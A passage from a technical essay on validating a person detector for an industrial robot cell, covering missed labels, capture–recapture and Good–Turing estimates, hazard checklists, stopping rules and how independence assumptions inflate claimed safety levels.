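|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
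| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

Penquitt and colleagues say that correcting the labels leaves detector rankings largely stable. This is true on COCO, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moves from last place to first. Many of its supposed false alarms turned out to be real objects. The other three detectors, unlike Grounding DINO, had trained on KITTI's original labels and had presumably learned not to report objects missing from them. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected COCO labels used to test whether image-describing models report objects that aren't there, and also found large changes in ranking.

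Missing labels also harm training, because the program treats the unlabelled person as background. When Braun and colleagues deleted a quarter of the boxes from their training images, the log-average miss rate rose from 9.4 to 11.7 per cent. Training on only three quarters of the data, fully labelled, gave 10.0 per cent, so it is better to leave out an image than to leave a person in it unlabelled.

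### When annotators and detector miss the same people

Suppose 10,000 people appear in a test set and the detector misses 100 of them, a true miss rate of 1.0 per cent. The annotators overlook 60 people, including 50 of the 100 that the detector misses. The detector then misses 50 of the 9,940 labelled people, so the measured miss rate is 0.50 per cent.

In general, if the detector misses M of N people, and the annotators overlook A, of whom B are also among the detector's misses, the measured rate is

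(M − B) / (N − A).

The error in the measured miss rate depends mainly on B, the number of people missed by both the annotators and the detector. If the annotators had overlooked 60 people at random, B would be about 0.6 and the measured rate would still be 1.0 per cent. Labels that are 99.4 per cent complete may therefore have little effect on the measured rate, or may leave half the misses out of it. A worker in grey overalls against a grey machine is hard for both humans and detectors to see, so B is probably well above its chance value.

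Using the detector to search for label errors doesn't help here. It can reveal the ten people it found but the annotators overlooked. Adding them to the labels gives 50 misses among 9,950 people, so the miss rate is still 0.50 per cent.

False labels raise a detector's measured miss rate. If annotators mark 50 coats on hooks as people and the detector correctly ignores them, it appears to have missed 50 more people. Engineers naturally investigate apparent misses and remove such labels. They should look just as hard for unlabelled people, because correcting only the errors that count against the detector lowers its measured miss rate.

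### Why two annotators can agree and both be wrong

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of a second catch carry marks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply this method, called capture–recapture, to any search by two or more people. If two annotators mark n₁ and n₂ people, with m in common, the estimated total is

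N̂ = n₁n₂ / m.

A common variant, Chapman's formula, is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how software engineers use the same approach to estimate how many defects inspectors missed.

Suppose two new annotators separately label the same 10,000 people. They mark 9,900 and 9,880, with 9,850 in common, so together they mark 9,930 different people and miss 70. The second annotator found 99.5 per cent of the people the first one marked. If that annotator had also found 99.5 per cent of everybody, there would be about 9,930 people in all. Both formulas give 9,930.15, which wrongly implies that the annotators missed almost nobody.

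The estimate fails because it assumes that the annotators overlook people independently. Suppose 9,930 of the people are easy to see and the other 70 are in deep shadow, where neither annotator sees them. Through lapses of attention, one annotator overlooks 30 of the easily seen people and the other overlooks 50 different ones, which produces the counts above. The counts would be the same if 700 people were in the shadow, or none.

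Close agreement between annotators is weak evidence that the labels are complete, because annotators who see the same images can miss the same people. When Zhang and colleagues had two people separately label about a tenth of the Caltech test images, the two sets of labels differed by one box. Both annotators had looked at the same still frames, without the surrounding video.

Replacing the second annotator with a detector leaves the same problem. Braun and colleagues found 230 unlabelled pedestrians by checking their detector's reports. They assumed that the detector had missed 30 per cent of all unlabelled pedestrians, which was about its miss rate for labelled people who were heavily hidden. They therefore estimated that there were 329 unlabelled pedestrians in total, or 0.7 per cent of the 48,000 in the test set. If the detector had instead missed 80 per cent of them, the total would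 be 1,150, or 2.4 per cent.

### Independent ground truth

To find the people whom both miss, a team needs a record that doesn't depend on seeing them in the test images. The simplest way to get one is to stage an entry with a known head count. A test leader writes down who enters, where they go and when they leave, and the annotators label the recording without seeing the list.

Suppose volunteers in grey overalls make 200 staged entries and crouch in dim light. The detector misses 30 of them, and the annotators overlook 12, including 10 that the detector also misses. The detector's miss rate is 15 per cent when calculated from the head count, but would be 20 out of 188, or 10.6 per cent, if calculated from the labels alone. The team also learns that its annotators overlook 6 per cent of people in this condition. Staging can measure these error rates only in conditions that someone thought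 to stage.

Badges or radio tags can record activity on ordinary working days. *Addressing Training Bias via Automated Image Annotation* (2018) combined a camera with wireless positioning to label pedestrians automatically. The default hardware wasn't precise enough to place bounding boxes, though emulations suggested that tuned hardware would do much better. Counting encounters requires less precision, since the record only has to show that somebody was near the arm between, say, 10:02 and 10:05. Tags miss visitors who don't wear them, and tracking staff raises privacy and consent questions.

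Extra sensors help if they fail for different reasons. A thermal camera may reveal a worker in grey overalls, and a pressure mat can register one behind a pallet.

Annotators can often use video to find people who are hidden in a still frame. Annotators for *YouTube-BoundingBoxes* (2017) started from one frame, worked forwards and backwards, and could use other frames to identify an object. In a factory recording, an annotator working forwards might see a worker walk behind a pallet and not come out. An annotator working backwards from the moment another worker stands up can tell that this worker was already crouching there when the recording began.

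The label should record presence and visibility separately, so that a completely hidden worker is included in tests of the whole system but left out of the detector's training data.

### Errors in attribute labels

Annotators also record posture, clothing and the other attributes that the team counts for coverage. Even a low error rate can badly distort the count for a rare value. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 encounters involve someone lying down, and annotators label all 10 correctly but wrongly mark 0.5 per cent of the others as lying down. These errors add about 25 encounters, which raises the count from 10 to about 35, above a required minimum of 30. If the detector misses 4 of the 10 and none of the 25, its measured miss rate for people lying down is 11 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

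The remedy takes little work because rare values have few entries. A second person can check every encounter labelled as lying down, and a random sample of the rest to look for any the first annotator missed.

Label definitions also cause errors. In *PanoPed*, "visibility" describes how clearly someone can be recognised, so a team that read it as the fraction of the person that is visible would put people in the wrong bands. *WiderPerson* (2019) puts heavily hidden people and people in unusual poses in one category, "partially-visible persons", so a team can't use it to count either group.

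Data cleaning can remove rare people from the labels. Roboflow (2020), a computer-vision company, republished a set of 7,035 images of workers with and without hard hats. In one image, three people who were apparently leaning over had the label "others", which appeared nowhere else. Roboflow deleted the label as a probable mistake and kept the image. If those three people had no other label, a detector trained on the image would learn to treat them as background.

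### Labels drafted by a model

Annotators work faster when a model draws the boxes first and they only correct them, but they may accept the model's mistakes. If a team drafts its test labels with the detector under test, and the annotators add none of the people it missed, the measured miss rate will be zero however many people it missed.

Annotators tend to accept suggestions, but the effect varies. Penquitt and colleagues compared their votes on what a box contained when they were shown a proposed answer and when they were not. Showing the proposal raised agreement with it from 73 to 90 per cent for kitchen objects in COCO, but agreement stayed at 88 per cent for people. Recognising a person inside a box is easy, though, and the test doesn't show whether annotators notice someone who has no box. *ECCV Caption* (2022) describes this problem for image captions, where annotators judge only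 the candidates that a model has selected.

The annotator's attitude to AI also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's annotations of tables of emissions data. Those who were more sceptical of AI corrected more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct annotations.

A model can also correct existing labels, but whether the correction seems to work may depend on the labels used for testing. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) compares a detector trained on COCO's original labels with one trained on labels that a model had revised. The detector trained on the original labels had the higher average precision on COCO's original validation labels (45.3 per cent against 43.3), but the one trained on the revised labels did better on validation labels from the company Sama (45.7 per cent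 against 44.7).

Braun and colleagues used no automatic help in labelling, to avoid favouring particular detectors. A factory team can reasonably use it for training images, where speed matters more and the test will show whether the result is good enough. For test images, annotators should mark everyone they can find before they see any model's boxes. If that isn't practical for the whole test set, the team can have a random sample labelled from scratch, using the full video, and count the people missing from the model-assisted labels.

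## Looking for conditions nobody listed

Annotators can record only the attributes on their form. If the form has no entry for wet floors, a dataset in which every floor is dry can still reach 100 per cent t-way coverage.

### Three kinds of omission

A team can list an attribute but leave out one of its values, such as a rain poncho under "clothing". It can also leave out a whole attribute, such as floor wetness, perhaps because nobody considered whether a wet floor would reflect the lamps. The detector may also depend on an image property that has no name, such as a particular mixture of fine texture and contrast along a sleeve.

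A colleague who reads the list may well think of ponchos. The wet floor is harder to think of because nothing on the list suggests it, but once someone thinks of it, the team can add "dry or wet" and mop the floor before the next recording. A property that nobody has named is harder to handle, because the team can't write it into the operating domain or tell a volunteer how to stage it.

If the listed attributes don't explain why a detector misses some people, the list may be missing a condition. Suppose the detector misses 6 of 40 workers who crouch in overalls under bright lamps, and all six misses happen just after cleaners washed the floor. The listed attributes have the same values in all 40 encounters, so the team should look for something else that differs.

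### Ryan and McDermid's objection

Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024) that a written operating domain may not match the conditions in which a neural network works. People describe the domain in terms that mean something to them, such as road layout, weather and types of road user. The network receives arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it works depend on patterns in those numbers that people may not have named. A team can therefore cover everything in the written domain, miss the conditions in which the model fails, and become falsely confident. Ryan and McDermid think a tighter description or more data will at best "plug a few more holes".

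Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained model to find out where it works, then comparing the result with the written operating domain. Safety engineers would deal with each gap in the cheapest effective way, and would retrain the model only if a gap was serious and they had no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid give no method for examining the model and are unsure how feasible it is. Someone would also have to translate the model's internal patterns into terms a safety engineer can use.

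The paper's two examples support a weaker claim than the one it argues for. In one, a detector labels street art on a building as a bus. In the other, a driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle before a fatal collision in Arizona in 2018. People can easily name both conditions, so a better list could have included them. The argument is still plausible for properties without names, but the paper doesn't give an example of one.

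A team can keep revising a written domain. Whenever testing reveals a new sensitivity, the team adds the condition to the domain and collects data for it, as the Fraunhofer researchers expect to do for their robot cell. This is a good defense of written domains for conditions like wet floors. But a test can reveal a sensitivity only if the test images contain the condition, and the team can add the condition only if somebody can describe it. Retraining may also remove one sensitivity and introduce another. Above all, the team can't tell from its past successful revisions how many are still to come.

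### A checklist of visual hazards

Experts can find unlisted attributes before they cause a missed detection by searching for them systematically. Chemical engineers do this with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if each quantity were higher, lower or otherwise different from what they intended. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, of the Austrian Institute of Technology, adapted the method to computer vision as CV-HAZOP.

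The experts followed the light from its source, through the air and off the objects, to the camera and then the program. For each location they listed parameters, such as the texture, position and reflectance of objects, and combined every parameter with each of a set of short guide words. They then tried to think of a situation that each combination could describe. For a robot cell, the exercise might produce entries like these.

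| Location | Parameter | Guide word | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | Sun through a roof window washes out a worker's outline |
| Air | Transparency | Less | Steam from a washing station hides a worker's legs |
| Objects | Reflectance | More | A wet floor mirrors the lamps around someone lying on it |
| Camera | Position | Other than | A forklift has knocked the camera out of line |

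The original study combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. Nine experts produced more than 900 entries over the course of a year, since one combination can have several meanings. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) reports 1,470 entries in the published checklist. Any one application needs far fewer. For stereo vision, which measures distance by comparing the images from two cameras, experts kept 289 of the original 947 entries.

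The researchers then marked the places in stereo test images where a listed hazard appeared. Stereo programs made significantly more errors there than in the images as a whole. Zendel et al. (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, extended the comparison to five datasets and nine programs, and again found that images with hazards tended to be difficult. The datasets consisted mostly of standard situations and lacked many of the hazards on the list.

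These results show that the listed hazards cause errors, at least in stereo vision. They don't show that the list is complete, because the researchers started from the hazards and looked for errors. A factory team can work in the other direction, taking each person its detector missed and looking for an entry that describes the situation. If 51 of 60 misses match an entry, the team can study the other nine for unlisted conditions.

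### Defect-based testing

Software testers sometimes start from a type of defect, such as division by zero, and write tests that would expose it. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) applies this idea to test data in four steps.

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as pairwise coverage or resistance to image noise, and identify the type of defect it can expose.
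2. Apply the measure to the test set. If the result falls short of the target, add data.
3. Run the model on the new data. If it performs worse than before, the new data have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.
4. Repeat with a different measure, to look for a different type of defect.

In Sahu and Carlan's first case study, a model that recognises stop signs missed 3.33 per cent of them in the original test set and 32.6 per cent with artificial snow added. The second model marks railway tracks in images taken from trains. Its test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent, but the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy. The model's score for overlap with the correct track area fell from 57.7 to 43.9 per cent with artificial fog, and to about 5 per cent with artificial sensor noise.

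Fog was a missing value of a known attribute, and the near-perfect coverage figure did not reveal the gap. The method found the weakness only because someone thought of fog. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that their process is only as good as the measures a team chooses. In one experiment, they also altered images of stop signs to produce combinations of neuron activity absent from the test set, and the model then failed to detect 98 per cent of the signs. This result is alarming only if a real camera could produce similar images, which they did not show.

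Because no test set will include every condition, Sahu and Carlan also recommend a monitor that rejects images in which the network's activity looks unfamiliar. In the snowy images that the monitor accepted, the model missed 7.9 per cent of the signs. In a robot cell, the arm would have to stop whenever the monitor rejected an image.

### Letting a program find the failures

If a team has many labelled images, a program can search them for groups of people whom the detector misses unusually often. One such program, DOMINO, uses a second network, CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers, and DOMINO uses these to find groups of similar images on which the model under test makes many errors. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes this approach along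 with others that search the metadata of simulated scenes.

DOMINO doesn't need a list of attributes, so it could in principle find a weakness that nobody has thought of. But *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports that it was hard to tell what the images in a group had in common, even by looking at them. One of the supposedly weak groups had slightly fewer errors than the data as a whole.

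That study instead searches along dimensions that people chose in advance. It found the five weakest groups of pedestrians for a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on the BDD100K street images. An engineer can read a group's description and act on it, but the method can't find an attribute outside the chosen dimensions. A team would do well to run both kinds of search and have people look through the groups that DOMINO finds. Neither search can find a weakness that involves only people the annotators overlooked or conditions that nobody recorded.

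Searching many groups also produces false discoveries. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of people whatever the conditions, and a program examines 200 separate groups of 20 people. About three of the groups will have a miss rate of 20 per cent or more by chance. The team should therefore record new people who fit the description of any group with a high miss rate and check whether the detector misses them too.

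The program can also find a real weakness but describe it wrongly. If most crouching workers in the data are in shadow, it may report crouching as the problem when the cause is shadow. The 2023 study addresses this with counterfactual checks, which test whether the result would have been different if only one property of the pedestrian had changed.

### The long tail

All these searches find some omissions. Whether a team can fix them all one by one depends on how many rare situations there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every problem they see.

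| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1 per cent |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

Before testing, the car is equally dangerous in both worlds, and the developers see about a thousand surprises in each. In the second world, their work improves safety by only 1 per cent. This is the long-tail problem, which Koopman also calls the heavy tail. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of Koopman's position, concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never make such a car acceptably safe, so the car must also detect when it is facing a surprise.

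Many of these surprises are ordinary things in unusual combinations. Koopman's slides include a person missed because they were next to a light pole and a cyclist missed in front of a dark vehicle. Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes an early system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. Yellow clothing is common, so a situation that is rare in the data may still occur often in the world.

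Koopman doubts that developers will solve the problem for self-driving cars in the foreseeable future, and points out that robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to help when a car's confidence is low. A factory has fewer kinds of situation than a city, and a robot arm can usually stop safely while someone works out what to do. But the arm stops only if something detects that the situation is unfamiliar, and Koopman warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in these cases.

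### Estimating how much is still unseen

A team can estimate how often it will meet something new without knowing what that will be. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds of situation that have occurred exactly once, f₁, and the total number of encounters, n:

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n.

To see why, suppose we remove one encounter at random from the record. The chance that its kind appears nowhere in the rest is f₁/n, the share of encounters whose kind occurred only once. The next real encounter is in much the same position relative to the whole record. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) traces the idea to wartime work on the Enigma codes, when Alan Turing wanted to check only some of the possible words and needed to know how likely he was to meet a new one.

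Suppose reviewers sort 50,000 encounters at a robot cell into kinds, and 25 kinds occur only once. The chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is about 25/50,000, or 1 in 2,000. At ten encounters an hour, a new kind appears about once every 200 hours. The estimate covers all the unseen kinds together, so the team can't learn from it how many there are.

It is also uncertain. *The Voice of Optimization* gives an upper limit that holds with confidence 1 − β, however the kinds are distributed:

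f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/β)/n).

For the robot cell at 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 4 per cent, or 1 in 24, so the guarantee is far weaker than the estimate. The estimate is especially unreliable when the record is small, and *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a stopping rule based on it alone can then end a search too early. For example, if 12 encounters consist of three kinds seen four times each, f₁ is zero and so is the estimated chance of meeting a new kind.

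The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. The invented figures below all describe the same 50,000 encounters.

| Kinds defined by | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next is new | Time between new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture and clothing | 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 5,000 hours |
| Those two, light and visible fraction | 25 | 1 in 2,000 | 200 hours |
| All eight attributes from the earlier list | 4,000 | 1 in 12.5 | 1.25 hours |

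Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in recordings from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. They divided the same 1,533 recordings of two people into 14, 44 and then 78 kinds, and the share in rarely seen kinds rose each time. When they divided another dataset still more finely, 95 per cent of it belonged to kinds seen fewer than five times. Although they present their method as a form of Good–Turing estimation, they calculated these results directly from the observed frequencies. This gives unseen kinds a share of zero, so the figures show how thin the data are but don't estimate how much is missing.

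If the kinds are only combinations of listed attributes, the estimate can't reveal an attribute that nobody listed. For example, if floor wetness isn't listed, a crouching worker in overalls on a wet floor would be counted as the same kind as one on a dry floor. Reviewers should therefore be free to create a new kind whenever an encounter looks unusual, and should write down why. Even then, they won't notice a property that only the detector responds to. They also need a record of encounters that doesn't depend on the detector.

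The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that the setting stays the same. If a contractor in an unfamiliar suit walks past the arm 12 times in one afternoon, the suit looks well established, though it should count as a single event. Counting each visit once avoids this. The team cannot use a summer's recordings to estimate how many new kinds of clothing will appear in winter.

The detector may still recognize a person in a new kind of situation, such as a worker in a carnival hat. The Good–Turing estimate does not measure the share of new kinds that the detector misses. If it misses one in ten, the robot cell in the example has one such miss about every 2,000 hours.

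### When to stop collecting

Teams often stop testing when they have covered everything on their list. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that even 100 per cent coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage measures what a team has tested, not how often the system fails in use.

Another rule is to continue until any kind of encounter with a given rarity would almost certainly have appeared. A kind that makes up a share p of encounters appears at least once in n independent encounters with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 10,000, this probability reaches 99 per cent after about 46,000 encounters.

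Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, developed a fuller version of this rule. They add one hypothetical unseen type to the known types of traffic situation, then simulate how many samples a new collection would need to include every type at least once. For an invented motorway dataset with 45 types and 50,000 samples, being 99 per cent sure of including an unseen type with a share of 1 in 10,000 took 46,561 samples, so collection could stop, but a share of 1 in 100,000 took 512,982, which meant collecting more. They leave developers to choose the unseen type's assumed share and admit that the choice is difficult. They also warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal situations that occur in the mountains.

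A team that waits for a single rare kind of surprise can miss many rarer kinds that add up, as Koopman's two worlds illustrate. After a billion miles, any kind that occurs once in 100 million miles would almost certainly have appeared, so a team that set its limit at that rate could stop in both worlds. But in the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 would have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then 990 new kinds per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure. In the world with 100 kinds, practically none would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would be close to zero.

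A team could also stop when further test data reveal no new weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues caution that the number of defects found is a poor guide to safety. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. Fixing dozens of these would hardly change the failure rate, while a single fault that often causes failures could account for most of it.

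The table applies the four rules to the robot cell with 50,000 encounters and 25 kinds seen once.

| Rule | Result for the robot cell | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every listed pair | Could stop after a few dozen staged images | Unlisted conditions don't count |
| Wait for one kind of a given rarity | Stop for 1 in 10,000, continue for 1 in 100,000 | Many rarer kinds can add up |
| Keep the Good–Turing estimate below a limit | Stop for a limit of 1 in 1,000, continue for 1 in 10,000 | Broad kinds make the estimate look low |
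| Stop when no new weaknesses appear | Depends on what the team tries | The team may have run out of ideas |

The Good–Turing limit is the best of these for deciding when to stop recording ordinary work, if the team sets the limit and defines what counts as a kind before looking at the results. It is unsuitable for staged recordings, because the team chooses how often each situation appears in them. The hazard checklist and the list of required combinations are better guides for staged recordings, because they include dangerous situations, such as a worker lying injured, that might not occur once in 50,000 ordinary encounters.

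Reviewers should keep counting new kinds after the robot goes into service. If the record predicts about one in 200 hours and they find five, chance is an unlikely explanation (the probability of five or more is about 0.4 per cent). They should find out what has changed in the hall and treat the old estimate as out of date.

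## Working out what the test data say about the rate of missed people

After a team stops collecting data, it still has to work out how often the detector will miss people who approach the arm. Suppose the team tested the detector on the 36 images that cover every pair of values from its eight attributes, and the detector found the person in all of them. The team could truthfully report full pairwise coverage and no misses. That result is not a failure rate, though using it as one would be convenient because 36 images take little time to collect.

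### What 36 perfect results rule out

If a detector misses a share p of people, it finds everyone in n independent images with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 36 images, p_max is 8.0 per cent. A detector that misses people at that rate would still pass the whole test about one time in 20.

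Even this weak limit holds only if the team drew the images at random from actual use. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), for the share of failures in a test to estimate the probability of failing when needed, the trials must be independent and the situations must occur as often in the test as in use. A set designed for pairwise coverage deliberately breaks the second condition, because it packs as many different pairs as possible into a few images.

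The formula doesn't use the coverage figure, so thirty-six random images that happened to show only upright workers would give the same limit of 8 per cent. For a particular pair, such as crouching in overalls, the designed set may contain only one or two images. The upper limit on the miss rate for that pair is 95 per cent after one success and 78 per cent after two.

### Weighting each group by how often it occurs

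Earlier examples weighted each group's miss rate by its share of real encounters. This is called stratified estimation, and it is a sound way to get an overall miss rate from the results for separate groups:

m = Σ wₖ × mₖ,

where wₖ is group k's share of encounters and mₖ is its miss rate. Every encounter must belong to exactly one group. Pairs of attribute values therefore can't serve as the groups, because with eight attributes each person belongs to 28 pairs at once.

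The invented robot cell from earlier sections might produce these test results.

| Group | Share of use | Test encounters | Missed | Miss rate | Share × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, ordinary clothes | 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.9% |
| Crouching | 9% | 300 | 30 | 10% | 0.9% |
| Protective suit | 1% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | 1,310 | 45 | | 2.3% |

The detector missed 45 of the 1,310 people in the test, or 3.4 per cent, but the weighted estimate for use is 2.3 per cent. The test figure depends on how many difficult encounters the team chose to stage. If the team staged another 300 crouching encounters with the same detector in the same hall, and the detector again missed 10 per cent of them, the test figure would rise to 4.7 per cent while the weighted estimate stayed at 2.3 per cent. Kurzidem and colleagues measured a miss rate of about a quarter on a deliberately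 difficult test set. For the same reason, that rate doesn't show how often their detector would miss people on an ordinary day.

The accuracy of the weighted estimate depends on its weights. Suppose the shares come from a log of 100 encounters, one of which involved a suited worker. If suited workers really made up 5 per cent of encounters, such a log would include at most one suited worker about 4 per cent of the time, so the team can't confidently rule out a 5 per cent share. If that were the true share, and the share of upright workers were correspondingly lower, the overall miss rate would be 4.3 per cent.

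*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language models, deals with short usage logs by giving each group a range of possible shares. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, in which a group with m of the M encounters in the log has an estimated share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). The assessor chooses s, and a larger s gives a wider, more cautious range. With s = 2, a group that never appears in a log of 100 encounters still gets a share of up to about 2 per cent.

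Weights also differ between customers. If the same detector is used in a hall where 20 per cent of encounters involve a protective suit, 9 per cent involve crouching and the rest involve upright workers, the estimated overall miss rate rises to 11.6 per cent. A manufacturer can therefore publish miss rates for each group, but not one overall rate that holds for every buyer.

Miss rates are also uncertain for groups with few test cases. Five misses in ten encounters are compatible with a true miss rate from 19 to 81 per cent. Even if the detector had found all ten suited workers, the upper limit would be 26 per cent.

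In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) had such a group when they estimated how often a lidar detector could cause a self-driving car to hit a stopped car ahead. They separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others. They had 67 crowded frames and 1,479 others, and used upper limits at 99 per cent confidence to allow for the small numbers. In their analysis, a crash was possible only with at least 14 misses during the 55 frames of a stop, so they calculated the chance of that many.

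| Scenes | Share, upper limit | Frames missed | Frames missed, upper limit | Chance of 14 or more misses | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 4.3% | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Others | 97.3% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of the total because there is so little data on them, even though the detector missed a smaller share of frames there. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the total would fall by nearly 90 per cent. A table like this is useful for deciding what to record next.

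Dividing the data more finely makes the problem worse. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) divides the possible inputs into many small cells and expects most of them to remain empty, because few correspond to a physically plausible image. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) assumes that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. A detector that only decides whether a person is present could meet that assumption and still be wrong almost half the time.

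The sum also leaves out situations outside the listed groups. If these make up 1 per cent of encounters and the detector misses everyone in them, the overall miss rate rises from 2.3 to 3.3 per cent.

### Fraunhofer's nine frames

Kurzidem and colleagues show in full how they get from a test set to a performance level. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people in their 2,520 test frames, a miss rate of about 0.2518 per person per frame. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for performance level b, they looked for a way to reduce the misses by combining frames.

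Suppose the arm stops if the detector reports a person in at least one of n consecutive frames. The system then misses someone only if the detector misses them in all n frames. If misses in different frames are independent, the probability of this is 0.2518ⁿ. That is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for eight frames and 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ for nine, so the researchers conclude that nine frames are enough.

The researchers add the condition that the samples must be statistically independent. They say this amounts to having no systematic errors or "functional insufficiencies", meaning shortcomings in a detector that is working as designed. But their own tests revealed two such shortcomings, one with a person bending to tie a shoe and one with a person largely hidden by a box they were carrying. The detector on its own therefore doesn't meet the condition, and the nine-frame result can't show that the robot cell meets level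 b. The researchers leave the remedies to the next round of development.

The calculation also compares a probability with an hourly rate. The 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ is the chance of missing a person in all nine frames of a group, while the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour. If ten people an hour approach the arm and the system has nine frames in which to notice each of them, it would miss 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ people per hour, about four times the limit. Using 11 frames instead of nine would bring the rate below the limit if the frames were independent.

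Combining frames in this way also combines their false alarms. If one frame in 100 contains a false alarm, independently of the other frames, about 8.6 per cent of nine-frame groups contain at least one, and each of these groups would stop the arm. The system may also take longer to react. At ten frames a second, nine frames last 0.9 seconds, during which a person walking at the written limit of 1.6 metres per second covers 1.4 metres.

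### Misses that last

A crouching worker looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so if the detector misses them in one frame because of their posture, it will probably miss them in the next.

The table shows four invented detectors. Each always misses some people. For everyone else, a miss in one frame is independent of misses in other frames. The last column assumes ten entries an hour.

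| People always missed | Frames missed for everyone else | Miss rate per frame | People missed in all nine frames | Average time between such misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 25.2% | 0.0004% | 2.8 years |
| 0.1% | 25.1% | 25.2% | 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 1% | 24.4% | 25.2% | 1% | 10 hours |
| 20% | 6.5% | 25.2% | 20% | 30 minutes |

In the bottom row, the rate per frame is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.065 = 0.252, the same as in the top row. This detector always misses 20 per cent of people, however many frames it has. Over nine frames, it detects practically all of the other 80 per cent. A miss rate calculated over separate frames doesn't show the difference between these detectors, although one of them misses someone every half hour.

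Real misses often lie between these extremes, because people stand up or turn round. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) models this by giving each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that can change between frames. Suppose 20 per cent of people are undetectable when they enter, and an undetectable person has a 95 per cent chance of staying undetectable in the next frame. About 66 per cent of those who enter undetectable (0.95⁸) remain so for all nine frames, so the system misses at least 13 per cent of people.

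Other safety calculations depend on misses being independent. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives requirements for a detector that helps warn pilots of no-entry signs at airports. The system checks 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. The safety target allows 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures each time an aircraft taxis. If misses are independent, a detector that misses the sign in 12.4 per cent of images just meets the target, and Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin.

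Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the detector never finds it. The miss rate per image rises only from 10 to 10.1 per cent, well within the 12.4 per cent. But the system now fails to confirm more than one sign in 1,000, over five times the target. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their calculation. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it.

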